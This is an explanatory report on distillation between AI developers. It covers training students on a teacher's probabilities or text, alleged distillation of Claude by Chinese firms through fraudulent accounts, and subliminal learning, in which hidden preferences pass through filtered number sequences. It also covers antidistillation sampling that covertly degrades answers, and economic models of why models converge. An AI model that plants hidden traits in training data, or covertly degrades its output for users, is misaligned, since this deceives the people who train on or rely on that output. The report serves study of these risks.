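A developer who has only the teacher's text sees a single word, say "influenza". The loss is then −ln *q*(influenza), which is 1.61 before training. This example alone would teach the student to be certain of influenza. But if the developer collects many answers, about three in ten will be bronchitis and one in ten pneumonia. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the text loss equals *L* plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. The same student therefore minimizes both losses, but training on text takes more examples to reach it. Even after 100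 answers to this one question, the share of pneumonia answers would typically be off by 3 percentage points. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and most sentences occur only once.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used both methods on small models to pass on a preference for a particular animal. Using probabilities gave more consistent results with less training.

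A company rarely has the probabilities that a rival's model assigns to tokens. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) points out that the risk of distillation gives companies a reason to hide them. Two companies' models may also divide text into tokens differently, so their probabilities do not correspond to the same tokens. When Tang and colleagues paired models from different families, they could compare only the tokens that had the same number in both vocabularies.

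Text can still teach a great deal if it includes the teacher's reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a trace, before its final answer, so the student can learn from a worked solution. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project in which a model trained further on only tens of thousands of traces could outperform o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

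A company can also use a rival's model as a grader. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could serve as rewards for training another model by trial and error. That model would learn to write answers that Claude grades highly, without copying any of Claude's sentences.

### Who accuses whom

Soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, critics accused the company of training on American models' outputs. DeepSeek's researchers published a rebuttal, but more detailed accusations followed in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused Alibaba of doing the same. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published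 in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, collects the figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, image analysis |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |
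| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

SCSP describes these numbers as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same activity, but it did not publish the records. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

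OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to Congress, as did White House officials in an April memo. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions.

The broadest accusation comes from three US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. Their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies above. The agencies say the six extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

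Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have been used to train the R1 released in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then the dates they give for the distillation are wrong. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which models were used to train which, though the copying may still have happened.

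China's government denies the accusations. In September, the commerce ministry called them groundless, said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

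The commerce ministry also countered in July that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. In September, it added that American companies' own research reports disclose this, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Xinhua's account of the September statement names neither the companies nor the reports.

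SCSP considers permission the key distinction between the two sides' complaints. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, whereas the ministry itself says that China's open models are available to American companies. Permission matters a great deal in law, but it does not change what a student model learns. Anyone who downloads an open model can see all its probabilities, so an American company that distils a Chinese open model can use the more exact form of training. A Chinese company that distils Claude has to train on text alone.

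### What a student picks up

Anthropic says that the campaigns it described in February all targeted the abilities that most set Claude apart, which were coding, using software tools and carrying out multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such copying should make rival models' abilities more alike, because the follower catches up where the leader had been unusual. But the three agencies say that Chinese companies try to take the best features of each American model. A model trained on answers from several others need not end up resembling any one of them, though companies that all copy the same few models may end up with similar ones.

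Copying of this kind is difficult to measure from outside. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, had a language model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10, almost as high as an earlier version of GPT-4o, which scored 4.24. Claude scored 3.74 and Meta's Llama 3.63. These differences depend on the measure, however. When Lee and colleagues counted shared word pairs, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored almost the same, at 0.220 and 0.213.

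They also looked for models that gave another company's name when questioned about their identity. Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-V3 and Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus made the most suspicious statements, and Claude and ByteDance's Doubao made almost none. Qwen-Max often referred to Claude. Any developer might collect another chatbot's answers by accident, because the internet is full of them. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no further training to act as assistants, made such mistakes more often than finished models. For the largest Llama tested, the rate was 29 per cent before the further training and 8 per cent after it. These mistakes show that a model was probably trained on another model's writing, but not whether its developer set out to copy that model.

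To check their similarity measure, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers, and its similarity scores rose. On one set of questions, the overall score went from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. On all three sets of questions and at every stage, the student model matched GPT-4o most closely in style, then in logical structure, then in content. This fits the impression that a student model picks up its teacher's style before its knowledge. But they tested the student on the same questions it had trained on, which makes the two models look more alike than they would on new questions.

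### Errors and safeguards

A student should also inherit its teacher's errors, because neither loss depends on whether the teacher's answer is right. If the teacher gives the wrong answer "influenza" six times in ten, the student learns to do the same. A developer can prevent some of this by discarding answers that fail a check, but checking is much harder for medical advice or history than for mathematics and programming, where it is easy.

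There is little direct evidence on how far this happens between rivals. A good test would measure how correlated two models' errors are before and after one learns from the other. The closest experiment, in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), trained small student models on the answers of a deliberately weakened teacher model. When the teacher's performance was reduced by 10 or 30 per cent, the student did worse at first but almost caught up after further training by trial and error. When it was reduced by 86 per cent, the damage remained. Inherited errors may therefore fade if the copier keeps training, at least on mathematics problems where a computer can check the answer.

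Safeguards seem to carry over less well than abilities. Anthropic says that copies made without permission are unlikely to keep the protections that stop a model from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but offers no test of this. Savani and colleagues likewise say, citing earlier work, that students often fail to inherit safe behaviour. One likely reason is that a copier who wants programming skill asks about programming. The teacher rarely refuses such requests, so the student sees few refusals.

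A company that copies a rival's model can also use it to give its own model different values. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write uncontroversial replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, probably so that DeepSeek's models would learn to steer conversations away from them. A model trained this way learns to write as fluently as Claude while avoiding topics that Claude would discuss.

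### Preferences hidden in numbers

A teacher model may pass on traits that no one can see in its answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue random-looking sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining replies often began to name the owl as its favourite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

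They found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and gave a mathematical reason. Training starts from random parameters. If two models started from the same ones, a given parameter has a similar function in both, so learning to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in roughly the direction the teacher's moved. In a model that started from different parameters, the same parameter may have an unrelated function. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. The instruction to love owls pushes the teacher's internal representations in a certain direction, and the effect of that push on unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, depends largely on the model.

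Tang and colleagues have since shown that a student can pick up its teacher's preference even when the two models don't share an origin. They used small models whose developers had published several versions with different starting parameters or a different order of training data. For comparison, they also had students learn from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every comparison student. The last column gives the typical increase in preference among those students.

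| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Models of different design | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the lower rates would very rarely occur by chance, so hidden preferences can pass from one family of models to another, though they lose most of their strength. Transfer could also occur mainly in one direction, because some models were effective teachers but weak students, or the reverse.

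How the copier trains strongly affects how often it picks up the teacher's preferences, even when both models belong to the same family. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student named the teacher's favourite animal 3 per cent of the time when training could change all its parameters freely, and 87 per cent when training could make only a very restricted kind of change. More data also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that the restriction and the extra data both favour simple solutions, and that adopting the preference may be one.

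A preference can spread further through ordinary sentences than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and a filter removed every answer that seemed to mention the country. Models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which careful readers could often identify. A company that copies a rival's model collects millions of ordinary answers, so these are probably a more realistic route for unintended traits than numbers.

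Models from rival companies may also share an origin, even if the companies aren't close partners. DeepSeek trained one of its small reasoning models on top of a Qwen model from Alibaba. Another company's model built on the same Qwen model could pass hidden preferences to DeepSeek's model, or pick them up from it, much more easily than Anthropic's models could.

### How much of the catch-up comes from copying

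Several of the accused companies release open-weight models, meaning that they publish the models' parameters so anyone can run them. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but the gap between the best of them and the best closed models roughly shows how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months and around 7 points.

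Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Copying could explain this if followers mainly copied the abilities that public tests measure, but so could developers training for the tests without copying anyone.

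Followers have stayed this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Copying is an obvious possible explanation, but the diminishing returns that Gundlach and colleagues described make up for some of the difference, and published research and skilled engineers help as well.

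The timing also suggests that copying does not fully explain why Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The three agencies date the copying from "at least late 2024". Unless it began much earlier, or most of the fall came in the last few months before January 2025, something else must have caused much of the fall.

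The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and SCSP puts the two models at 158 and 163 points. But Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, and K3 was out by late July. Any data Moonshot collected from Fable 5 in those few weeks could have gone only into the last stages of K3's training, though K3 may have learned from earlier Claude models before that.

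The effect of copying also can't be judged from its volume. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are a tiny share of the total it alleges, but tens of thousands of good reasoning traces can noticeably improve a model. Copied data and a company's own work also reinforce each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests on small models, training by trial and error nearly always beat distillation, and distillation followed by trial and error beat either method alone. SCSP, which is worried about the copying, says benchmark results alone cannot separate its effect from China's own progress.

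It might be more informative to measure how the lag changes after a leading company successfully cuts off a copier. The lag has widened slightly since October 2025, but this is poor evidence of what a cutoff does, because any restrictions in place had evidently not stopped the copying. Anthropic dates the largest campaign it alleges, by Alibaba, to April–June 2026.

### Answers designed to teach badly

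A company that sells its model's answers has to show them to customers, some of whom may be competitors. The simplest protection is to show less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give users of their reasoning models a summary instead of the full reasoning trace. Javaheri and colleagues found that these summaries protect much less than they seem to once a copier continues training.

The three agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Honest customers wrongly flagged as copiers would then get worse answers without knowing why. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest accounts. It would flag 1,094 accounts, of which 999, or 91 per cent, would belong to honest customers. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that will not make its service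 worse for legitimate customers, but it has not shown how well they work.

Savani and colleagues proposed a method that would not require the company to identify the copier. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's choice of words so that a student trained on them gets worse at some task, such as mathematics. It works as follows:

1. The company takes a small model of its own, the proxy, to stand in for the unknown student.
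2. It calculates which change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on the task.
3. It makes a second version of the proxy with a tiny change in that direction.
4. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, the company compares the two proxies. It raises the probability of tokens that the worse proxy favours more than the original does, and lowers the others.

In symbols, the teacher picks token *v* with a probability proportional to

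*p*(*v*)^(1/*τ*) × *e*^(*λ*Δ(*v*)), where Δ(*v*) = (ln *q*′(*v*) − ln *q*(*v*)) / *ε*.

Here *p* is the teacher's ordinary probability, *q* and *q*′ are those of the original and the worsened proxy, and *ε* is the size of the change. The temperature *τ* controls how random the teacher's choices are, and *λ* controls the strength of the defence. For example, suppose the teacher would write "therefore" with probability 0.6 and "hence" with probability 0.4. If *τ* is 1 and *λ*Δ is −0.5 for "therefore" and 0.5 for "hence", the probability of "hence" rises to about 0.64. A reader would not notice the change, but thousands of such choices can add up to poor training data.

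This is the surrogate attack with the roles reversed, since the copied company builds a stand-in for the copier's model and hopes that the effect transfers to the real one. In Savani and colleagues' test, the effect transferred from a Qwen proxy to a Llama student. The teacher still solved 70 per cent of the problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than if it had never seen them. Simply making the teacher more random harmed the student as much only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 per cent.

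Later work has found several problems with the method. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that it can make a model answering an English question switch to another language in the middle of its reasoning. The final answer stays correct, so a test that checks only final answers would miss the damage. Javaheri and colleagues found that even the mildest setting they tried lowered the teacher's performance by 10 per cent, which they think would be too much for a commercial product. Students trained on the teacher's answers still recovered after further training. These experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones, so the loss may differ in size, but it would affect customers whether or not anyone was copying the model.

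Researchers have tried to reduce this drawback. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* rewrites traces so that they stay informative to human readers but are less useful for training a student model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, and treats the defence as a game in which a copier may notice altered text and discard it. If a company does this well, neither copiers nor its paying customers can easily detect the faults in its text.

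### Hiding the method along with the answer

Even a perfect defence of this kind would protect only what the model writes. Copying also gives companies a reason to disclose less about how they built their models, since a rival who knows the method can learn more from the same answers. Savani and colleagues expect the threat of distillation to make leading companies place broader restrictions on how people interact with their models. Anthropic has already tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers often abused those routes. As a result, some of the outsiders best placed to study its models now face more obstacles.

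This kind of secrecy may eventually limit how alike competing systems become. Developers have built similar systems partly because they read the same papers, and a follower that can no longer learn the leader's methods may have to invent its own. But the follower would still have the leader's answers to imitate, so its model's writing could become more like the leader's even as the two companies' training methods become more different.

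A company also can't hide too much of its model's answers without ruining its product. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks a model for a mathematical proof. The company could leave out some steps so that a rival learns less from the proof, but the researcher needs those steps too.

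## Competition for the same users and rankings

Two companies trying to please the same customers can end up with similar products, even if neither studies the other's models. Economists have asked since the 1920s whether competition for customers makes products more alike. The answer depends on what else the companies compete over, especially price.

### Two shops on a street

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. Both sell the same goods, and each customer buys wherever the price plus the cost of carrying the goods home is lower. The street can also represent a range of possible products. A shop's position then represents the design of its product, and the cost of carrying the goods home represents how much a customer minds that the product differs from what they wanted.

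In the simplest version, both shops charge the same fixed price, so customers go to the nearer one. A shop that moves towards its rival keeps everyone behind it and wins some of the customers in between. Both shops therefore end up side by side in the middle.

Hotelling's own shops also choose their prices. Suppose the street has length *l*, shop A is at distance *a* from the left end, shop B is at distance *b* from the right end, and carrying goods costs *c* per unit of distance. If each shop charges the best price it can given the other's, A's profit is

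(*c*/2) × (*l* + (*a* − *b*)/3)²

Seller A's profit grows as it gets further from its end of the market, so A should move towards seller B. In Hotelling's example, the market is a line 35 units long, with A 4 units from one end and B 1 unit from the other. Transport costs 1 per unit of distance. A charges 36 and earns a profit of 648. By Hotelling's formula, A would earn 722 if it were 10 units from its end. Hotelling concluded that there is "an undue tendency for competitors to imitate each other".

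Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found a mistake in this argument. Hotelling's formula holds only if neither shop would earn more by cutting its price enough to take the whole street. In his example, the formula still holds when A is 10 units from its end. At 11 units, it gives B a profit of about 501, but B could earn about 537 by charging just over 15, a price low enough to win even the customers at A's door. A would then cut its price too, and no pair of prices would be stable. Two shops at equal distances from their ends have stable prices only if each stays within its own quarter of the street (or if they share one spot and charge nothing). The formula therefore cannot show that the shops would keep moving until they met.

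D'Aspremont and colleagues then made the cost of a journey rise with the square of its length. With this change, stable prices exist wherever the shops are, and A's profit becomes

(*c*/2) × (*l* − *a* − *b*) × (*l* + (*a* − *b*)/3)²

The new factor, *l* − *a* − *b*, is the distance between the shops. Both shops do best at opposite ends of the street. On a street of length 10 with *c* = 1, shops at the ends each charge 100, serve half the street and earn 500. If A moves one unit towards B, it serves 5.17 units of the street instead of 5, but its price falls to 93 and its profit to about 480.

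With fixed prices, a shop only has to consider how many customers it attracts. If it sets its own price, it also has to consider how much it can charge, and a similar rival nearby forces prices down. The way travel costs rise with distance also matters, because d'Aspremont and colleagues had to assume a particular form to get stable prices wherever the shops were located. But in *Product differences and prices*, they showed that, under assumptions like Hotelling's, shops don't tend to move together if stable prices always exist.

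This reasoning suggests that free chatbots, which compete at a fixed price of zero, will be more alike than models that companies sell to businesses and can discount. But even free chatbots may not become fully alike. Smithies (1941) noted in *Optimum Location in Spatial Competition* that Hotelling's theory had explained why the Republican and Democratic platforms were so similar in 1928, but that by 1941 neither party felt free to pursue undecided voters in the centre, because it might lose supporters at the edges. A company that makes its chatbot blander to suit the average user could likewise lose people with unusual needs, who may stop using chatbots altogether.

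### Choosing the same research

Companies also choose which research to do, often before they have anything to sell. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two laboratories that each pick one project. The more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together, but projects far from the usual approach cost more. The laboratory with the better result takes the whole reward, while society benefits only from the better result, whichever laboratory achieves it. Under these assumptions, the laboratories choose projects that are too similar for society's benefit.

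An invented example shows why. A discovery is worth 100, and two laboratories split the value equally if both make it. The standard method works with probability 0.4, and if both laboratories use it, they succeed or fail together. An unusual method works with probability 0.2, independently of the standard one.

| | First laboratory expects | Second laboratory expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|---|
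| Both use the standard method | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Only the second uses the unusual method | 36 | 16 | 52 |

Society gains 12 if the second laboratory tries a different method, because at least one laboratory is then more likely to succeed. But the second laboratory loses 4, since most of the benefit goes to its rival, so it stays with the standard method.

Dasgupta and Maskin compare what competing laboratories do with what would be best for society. They do not show that stronger competition makes projects more alike. *The road not taken* uses a different model and finds that more intense competition between firms increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication.

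The example can produce either result, depending on how much each laboratory earns when both succeed. Suppose they then undercut each other's prices, so that each earns 30 instead of 50. Two laboratories using the standard method now expect 12 each, while one that switches to the unusual method expects 14.4. Switching is more profitable whenever each laboratory would earn less than 37.5 from a shared success. Fierce price competition therefore pushes laboratories toward different methods for the same reason that it pushes shops apart.

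Competition can also draw companies to the same problems, even when their methods differ. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) finds that competing firms put too many resources into the research areas with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon. A company can sometimes follow a rival while knowing very little about its work. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a history of the transistor, that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have built one just from knowing it was possible.

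### The leaderboard game

AI developers compete on public rankings as well as on price and research. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen treat this as a game. Each developer decides how much to invest in several inputs, and its production function turns that investment into a score for each skill, such as coding or creative writing. Developer *i* has the payoff

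*u*ᵢ = (1/(*N* − 1)) × Σⱼ Σₖ *w*ₖ *σ*(*θ*ᵢₖ − *θ*ⱼₖ) − *c*(*x*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of developers, *j* runs over the rivals and *k* over the skills. Developer *i*'s score in skill *k* is *θ*ᵢₖ, and that skill's weight in the ranking is *w*ₖ. The weights add up to 1. The function *σ* turns a lead into a probability of winning a comparison. A common choice is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) for a lead of *z*. The last term is the cost of the developer's total investment, *x*ᵢ.

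Suppose two developers compete on two equally weighted skills. One developer leads by 1 in coding and trails by 1 in writing. It wins 73 per cent of the coding comparisons and 27 per cent of the writing ones, or half overall.

If all developers have the same production function, the game has an equilibrium in which they all invest in the same way and have identical capability profiles. They face the same ranking and the same possibilities, so the best choice for one is also the best for the others. Small differences in production functions lead to small differences in profiles, provided that a slight change in one developer's situation does not cause large changes elsewhere. Companies that use similar chips, data and published methods may have nearly the same production function.

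A developer has a comparative advantage in a skill if it can improve that skill more cheaply, relative to other skills, than its rival can. Raman and colleagues give an example in which this leads to complete specialisation. Two developers compete in two equally weighted skills, and each is strong in the skill where the other is weak. An investment of *x* raises a developer's score by ln(1 + *x*) in its strong skill and by a quarter as much in its weak skill. Each unit of investment costs 1/18.

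In equilibrium, each developer invests 1 in its strong skill and nothing in its weak one. At that point, a little more investment in the strong skill would gain 1/18 per unit, which equals its cost. Even the first investment in the weak skill would gain only 1/36 per unit. Investment in the weak skill is a quarter as effective as in the strong one. If it were more than half as effective, each developer would invest in both.

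Each developer in this example wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its strong skill and one-third in the other, or half overall. Their ranking is the same as if neither had invested, although users now have a better model for each skill.

### How different developers end up alike

Developers with very different production functions do not necessarily build different models. In Raman and colleagues' counter-example, two developers each have two inputs, and the ranking weights skill 1 at 0.35 and skill 2 at 0.65. The table shows how strongly each input raises each skill.

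| | Effect on skill 1 | Effect on skill 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1, input 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Developer 1, input 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Developer 2, input 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Developer 2, input 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Developer 1 invests only in input 2, and developer 2 only in input 1. Developer 1 scores 0.022 and 0.326, and developer 2 scores 0.021 and 0.292. Raman and colleagues compare these profiles by treating each pair of scores as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The cosine is 0.99999, where 1 would mean that the relative strengths are identical.

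This happens because each developer has an effective way to improve the skill that counts most, even though their methods have nothing in common. If the weights were swapped, both would start by investing in skill 1 instead. Similarly, an export ban may force one country's developers to use different chips and training methods, but they could still end up with the same strengths as their foreign rivals if both groups want to top the same ranking.

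A shared ranking can therefore lead developers to build models with similar strengths and weaknesses, even if they share no technology and don't copy each other. This gives the people who run rankings some influence over how alike models become. They can make a skill more valuable to every developer by giving it more weight, and how they combine the results also matters. Raman and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Kate Donahue and Manish Raghavan found that ranking by ordinary win rate can make models more alike, while other ways of weighting the wins can encourage specialisation.

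Developers do not always settle on fixed investments. If judges reliably notice very small differences, a developer that is slightly behind can gain a great deal by overtaking the leader, who then has the same reason to respond. Raman and colleagues describe a case in which no pair of fixed investments is stable, much as the shops have no stable prices when they are too close together.

### What the rankings show

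To see whether real developers behave like this, Raman and colleagues used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. LM Arena rates models separately in 28 categories, and the researchers used the eight that were consistently available, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

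To compare profiles, they took each developer's best model at each date and subtracted its overall strength and the average for each category. What remained showed where a developer did better or worse than expected. On average, two developers' remaining strengths were about as similar as in randomly shuffled data, with cosines of −0.048 and −0.051. Raman and colleagues read this as little evidence of a common profile. But subtracting the category averages removes any pattern that all developers share, in the real and the shuffled data alike, so this comparison could hardly have found one. It says more about groups of developers:

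- Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and weak in coding and mathematics.
- OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong in following instructions and answering long requests, and weak in the English category.
- IBM and Microsoft were relatively strong in mathematics, and weak in creative writing and long conversations.

Some of these differences last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If strengths changed at random each quarter, almost no combination would stay on the same side for more than two years. Some of this persistence is automatic, though, because the same model can remain a developer's best for several quarters. The overall size of the differences grew and then shrank, so profiles have recently become more alike, but they still differ.

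Raman and colleagues also studied 106 cases, from 12 developers, in which a new model replaced the developer's previous best one. For every 10 points by which the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one improved by an extra 4.8 points. Random errors in the ratings would produce an extra improvement of only about 1.0 to 1.4 points, and Raman and colleagues corrected for these errors.

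Developers can catch up at this rate and still have lasting differences in profile. The calculation includes a separate usual rate of improvement for each developer in each category, so it mainly compares unusually large gaps with that developer's usual gaps. A company can recover from an exceptionally weak model in mathematics and still be worse at mathematics than its rivals year after year.

It is also doubtful that developers were reacting to their rivals. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from the strength of its best rival, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (coefficient −0.078, standard error 0.116). A developer that never looked at a leaderboard might still improve most where its last model was weakest, because improvements are easier there. A developer could also have closed the gap by distilling a rival's answers, and the ratings cannot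 show which happened.

The evidence that performance levels are converging is stronger. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap in rating between the leader and lower-ranked models shrank as follows:

| Model's rank | Reduction in its gap to the leader |
|---|---|
| 10th | 53% |
| 20th | 61% |
| 50th | 66% |

More models on the list would bring 50th place closer to the top even if no developer caught up, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model 100 points behind the leader wins about 36 per cent of their head-to-head comparisons. Part of the narrowing could also come from voters, who may be unable to tell which of two models is better once both answer everyday questions well, even if the models differ a great deal on harder work. Epoch AI's benchmark-based index showed no such narrowing between the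 best open and closed models from October 2025 to May 2026.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, became less concentrated among developers as the gaps narrowed. Raman and colleagues calculated the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, while two with shares of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.2. The effective number grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers may have wanted models with different strengths, or they may have chosen among similar models by price. OpenRouter handles only part of AI use, and it sometimes picks the model automatically.

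None of this shows that leaderboards caused the changes. Raman and colleagues point out that competition and model development influence each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They also assume in their game that developers want to win as many comparisons as possible, while real companies may care more about ranking first. A different profile of ratings may make little practical difference to users.

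### Being right where the rival is wrong

A leaderboard rewards a good answer even if every other model gives the same one, but in some markets a good answer loses value when competitors give it too. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, illustrates this with the word game Scattergories, where players might have to name a fish that begins with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. "Salmon" is correct, but "snapper" is more likely to score.

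His model concerns people who use AI tools to produce things they sell or publish. Someone who produces an item of type *k* receives

*d*ₖ / *C*ₖ^*γ*

where *d*ₖ is the value of that type, *C*ₖ is the number of people who produced it, and *γ* measures how much similarity hurts them. When *γ* is 1, they share the value equally.

Suppose two writers use the same AI tool, and a romance is worth 3 and a western 2. If both choose the same genre, they split its value, so two romances earn 1.5 each. If each writes a romance with probability *p*, a writer expects 3(1 − *p*/2) from a romance and 2(1 − (1 − *p*)/2) from a western. The two are equal when *p* is 4/5, and each writer then gets 1.8 on average. Both would average 1.9 if *p* were 3/5, but each could then gain by writing romances more often. As in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, competitors differ less than would be best for them together.

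Raghavan proves that this holds generally in his model, and that variety increases with more competitors or a higher *γ*. The share of romances falls to about 68 per cent with three writers and approaches 60 per cent as the number of writers becomes very large. If a story is worth something only when nobody else writes the same type, as in Scattergories, the share falls to 60 per cent with just two writers.

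Raghavan assumes that users can prompt a tool to give its less likely answers more often, but cannot change how it ranks its answers. Someone who wants to stand out may therefore have to switch tools. When Raghavan tested this with language models playing Scattergories, changing the prompt altered a model's ranking only a little, while different models could rank answers very differently. Which model was best depended on how much competition it faced, and worse models could still keep some users. So a developer could have a reason to sell a model that scores lower on a benchmark but gives rarer answers.

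Raghavan concludes that AI tools are unlikely to keep making content more uniform in competitive markets. The experiments on open questions give some reason to doubt this, because models from different companies mostly gave the same metaphor for time. Switching between them would not have helped a poet much. But most people who ask a chatbot for a metaphor lose nothing if a stranger gets the same one. Similarly, in Raghavan's example, teachers who use AI to write homework problems have no reason to avoid each other's problems until someone publishes the solutions.

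The same incentive exists in markets where customers want correct predictions. Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz (2019), in *Regression Equilibrium*, study competition of this kind, in which a firm gains by being right where its rival is wrong. Imagine 100 people who want to know what their homes are worth, of whom 70 own flats and 30 own farmhouses. An established firm's model is accurate for all the flats and none of the farmhouses. People use whichever firm is accurate for their home, and split evenly if both are. A new firm can choose between two models:

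| New firm's model | Accurate for | New firm's customers | Established firm's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the established model | 70 flats | 35 | 35 |
| Farmhouse model | 30 farmhouses and 20 flats | 40 | 60 |

The farmhouse model is accurate for only 50 homes instead of 70, but it attracts more customers, which gives its maker an incentive to differ from rivals. Language models' errors are correlated, and more so among the more accurate models, which suggests that this incentive isn't strong among their makers. One likely reason is that customers often can't tell in advance which model will be right, so they choose the one with the best overall reputation.

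### Why this needs no hostility

The established firm in this example benefits if the new firm is different, because it keeps 60 customers instead of 35. The first laboratory also benefits when the second tries an unusual method, because it expects 36 instead of 20, and shops can charge more when they are far apart. Difference can benefit companies even if neither wants to harm the other or fears an attack.

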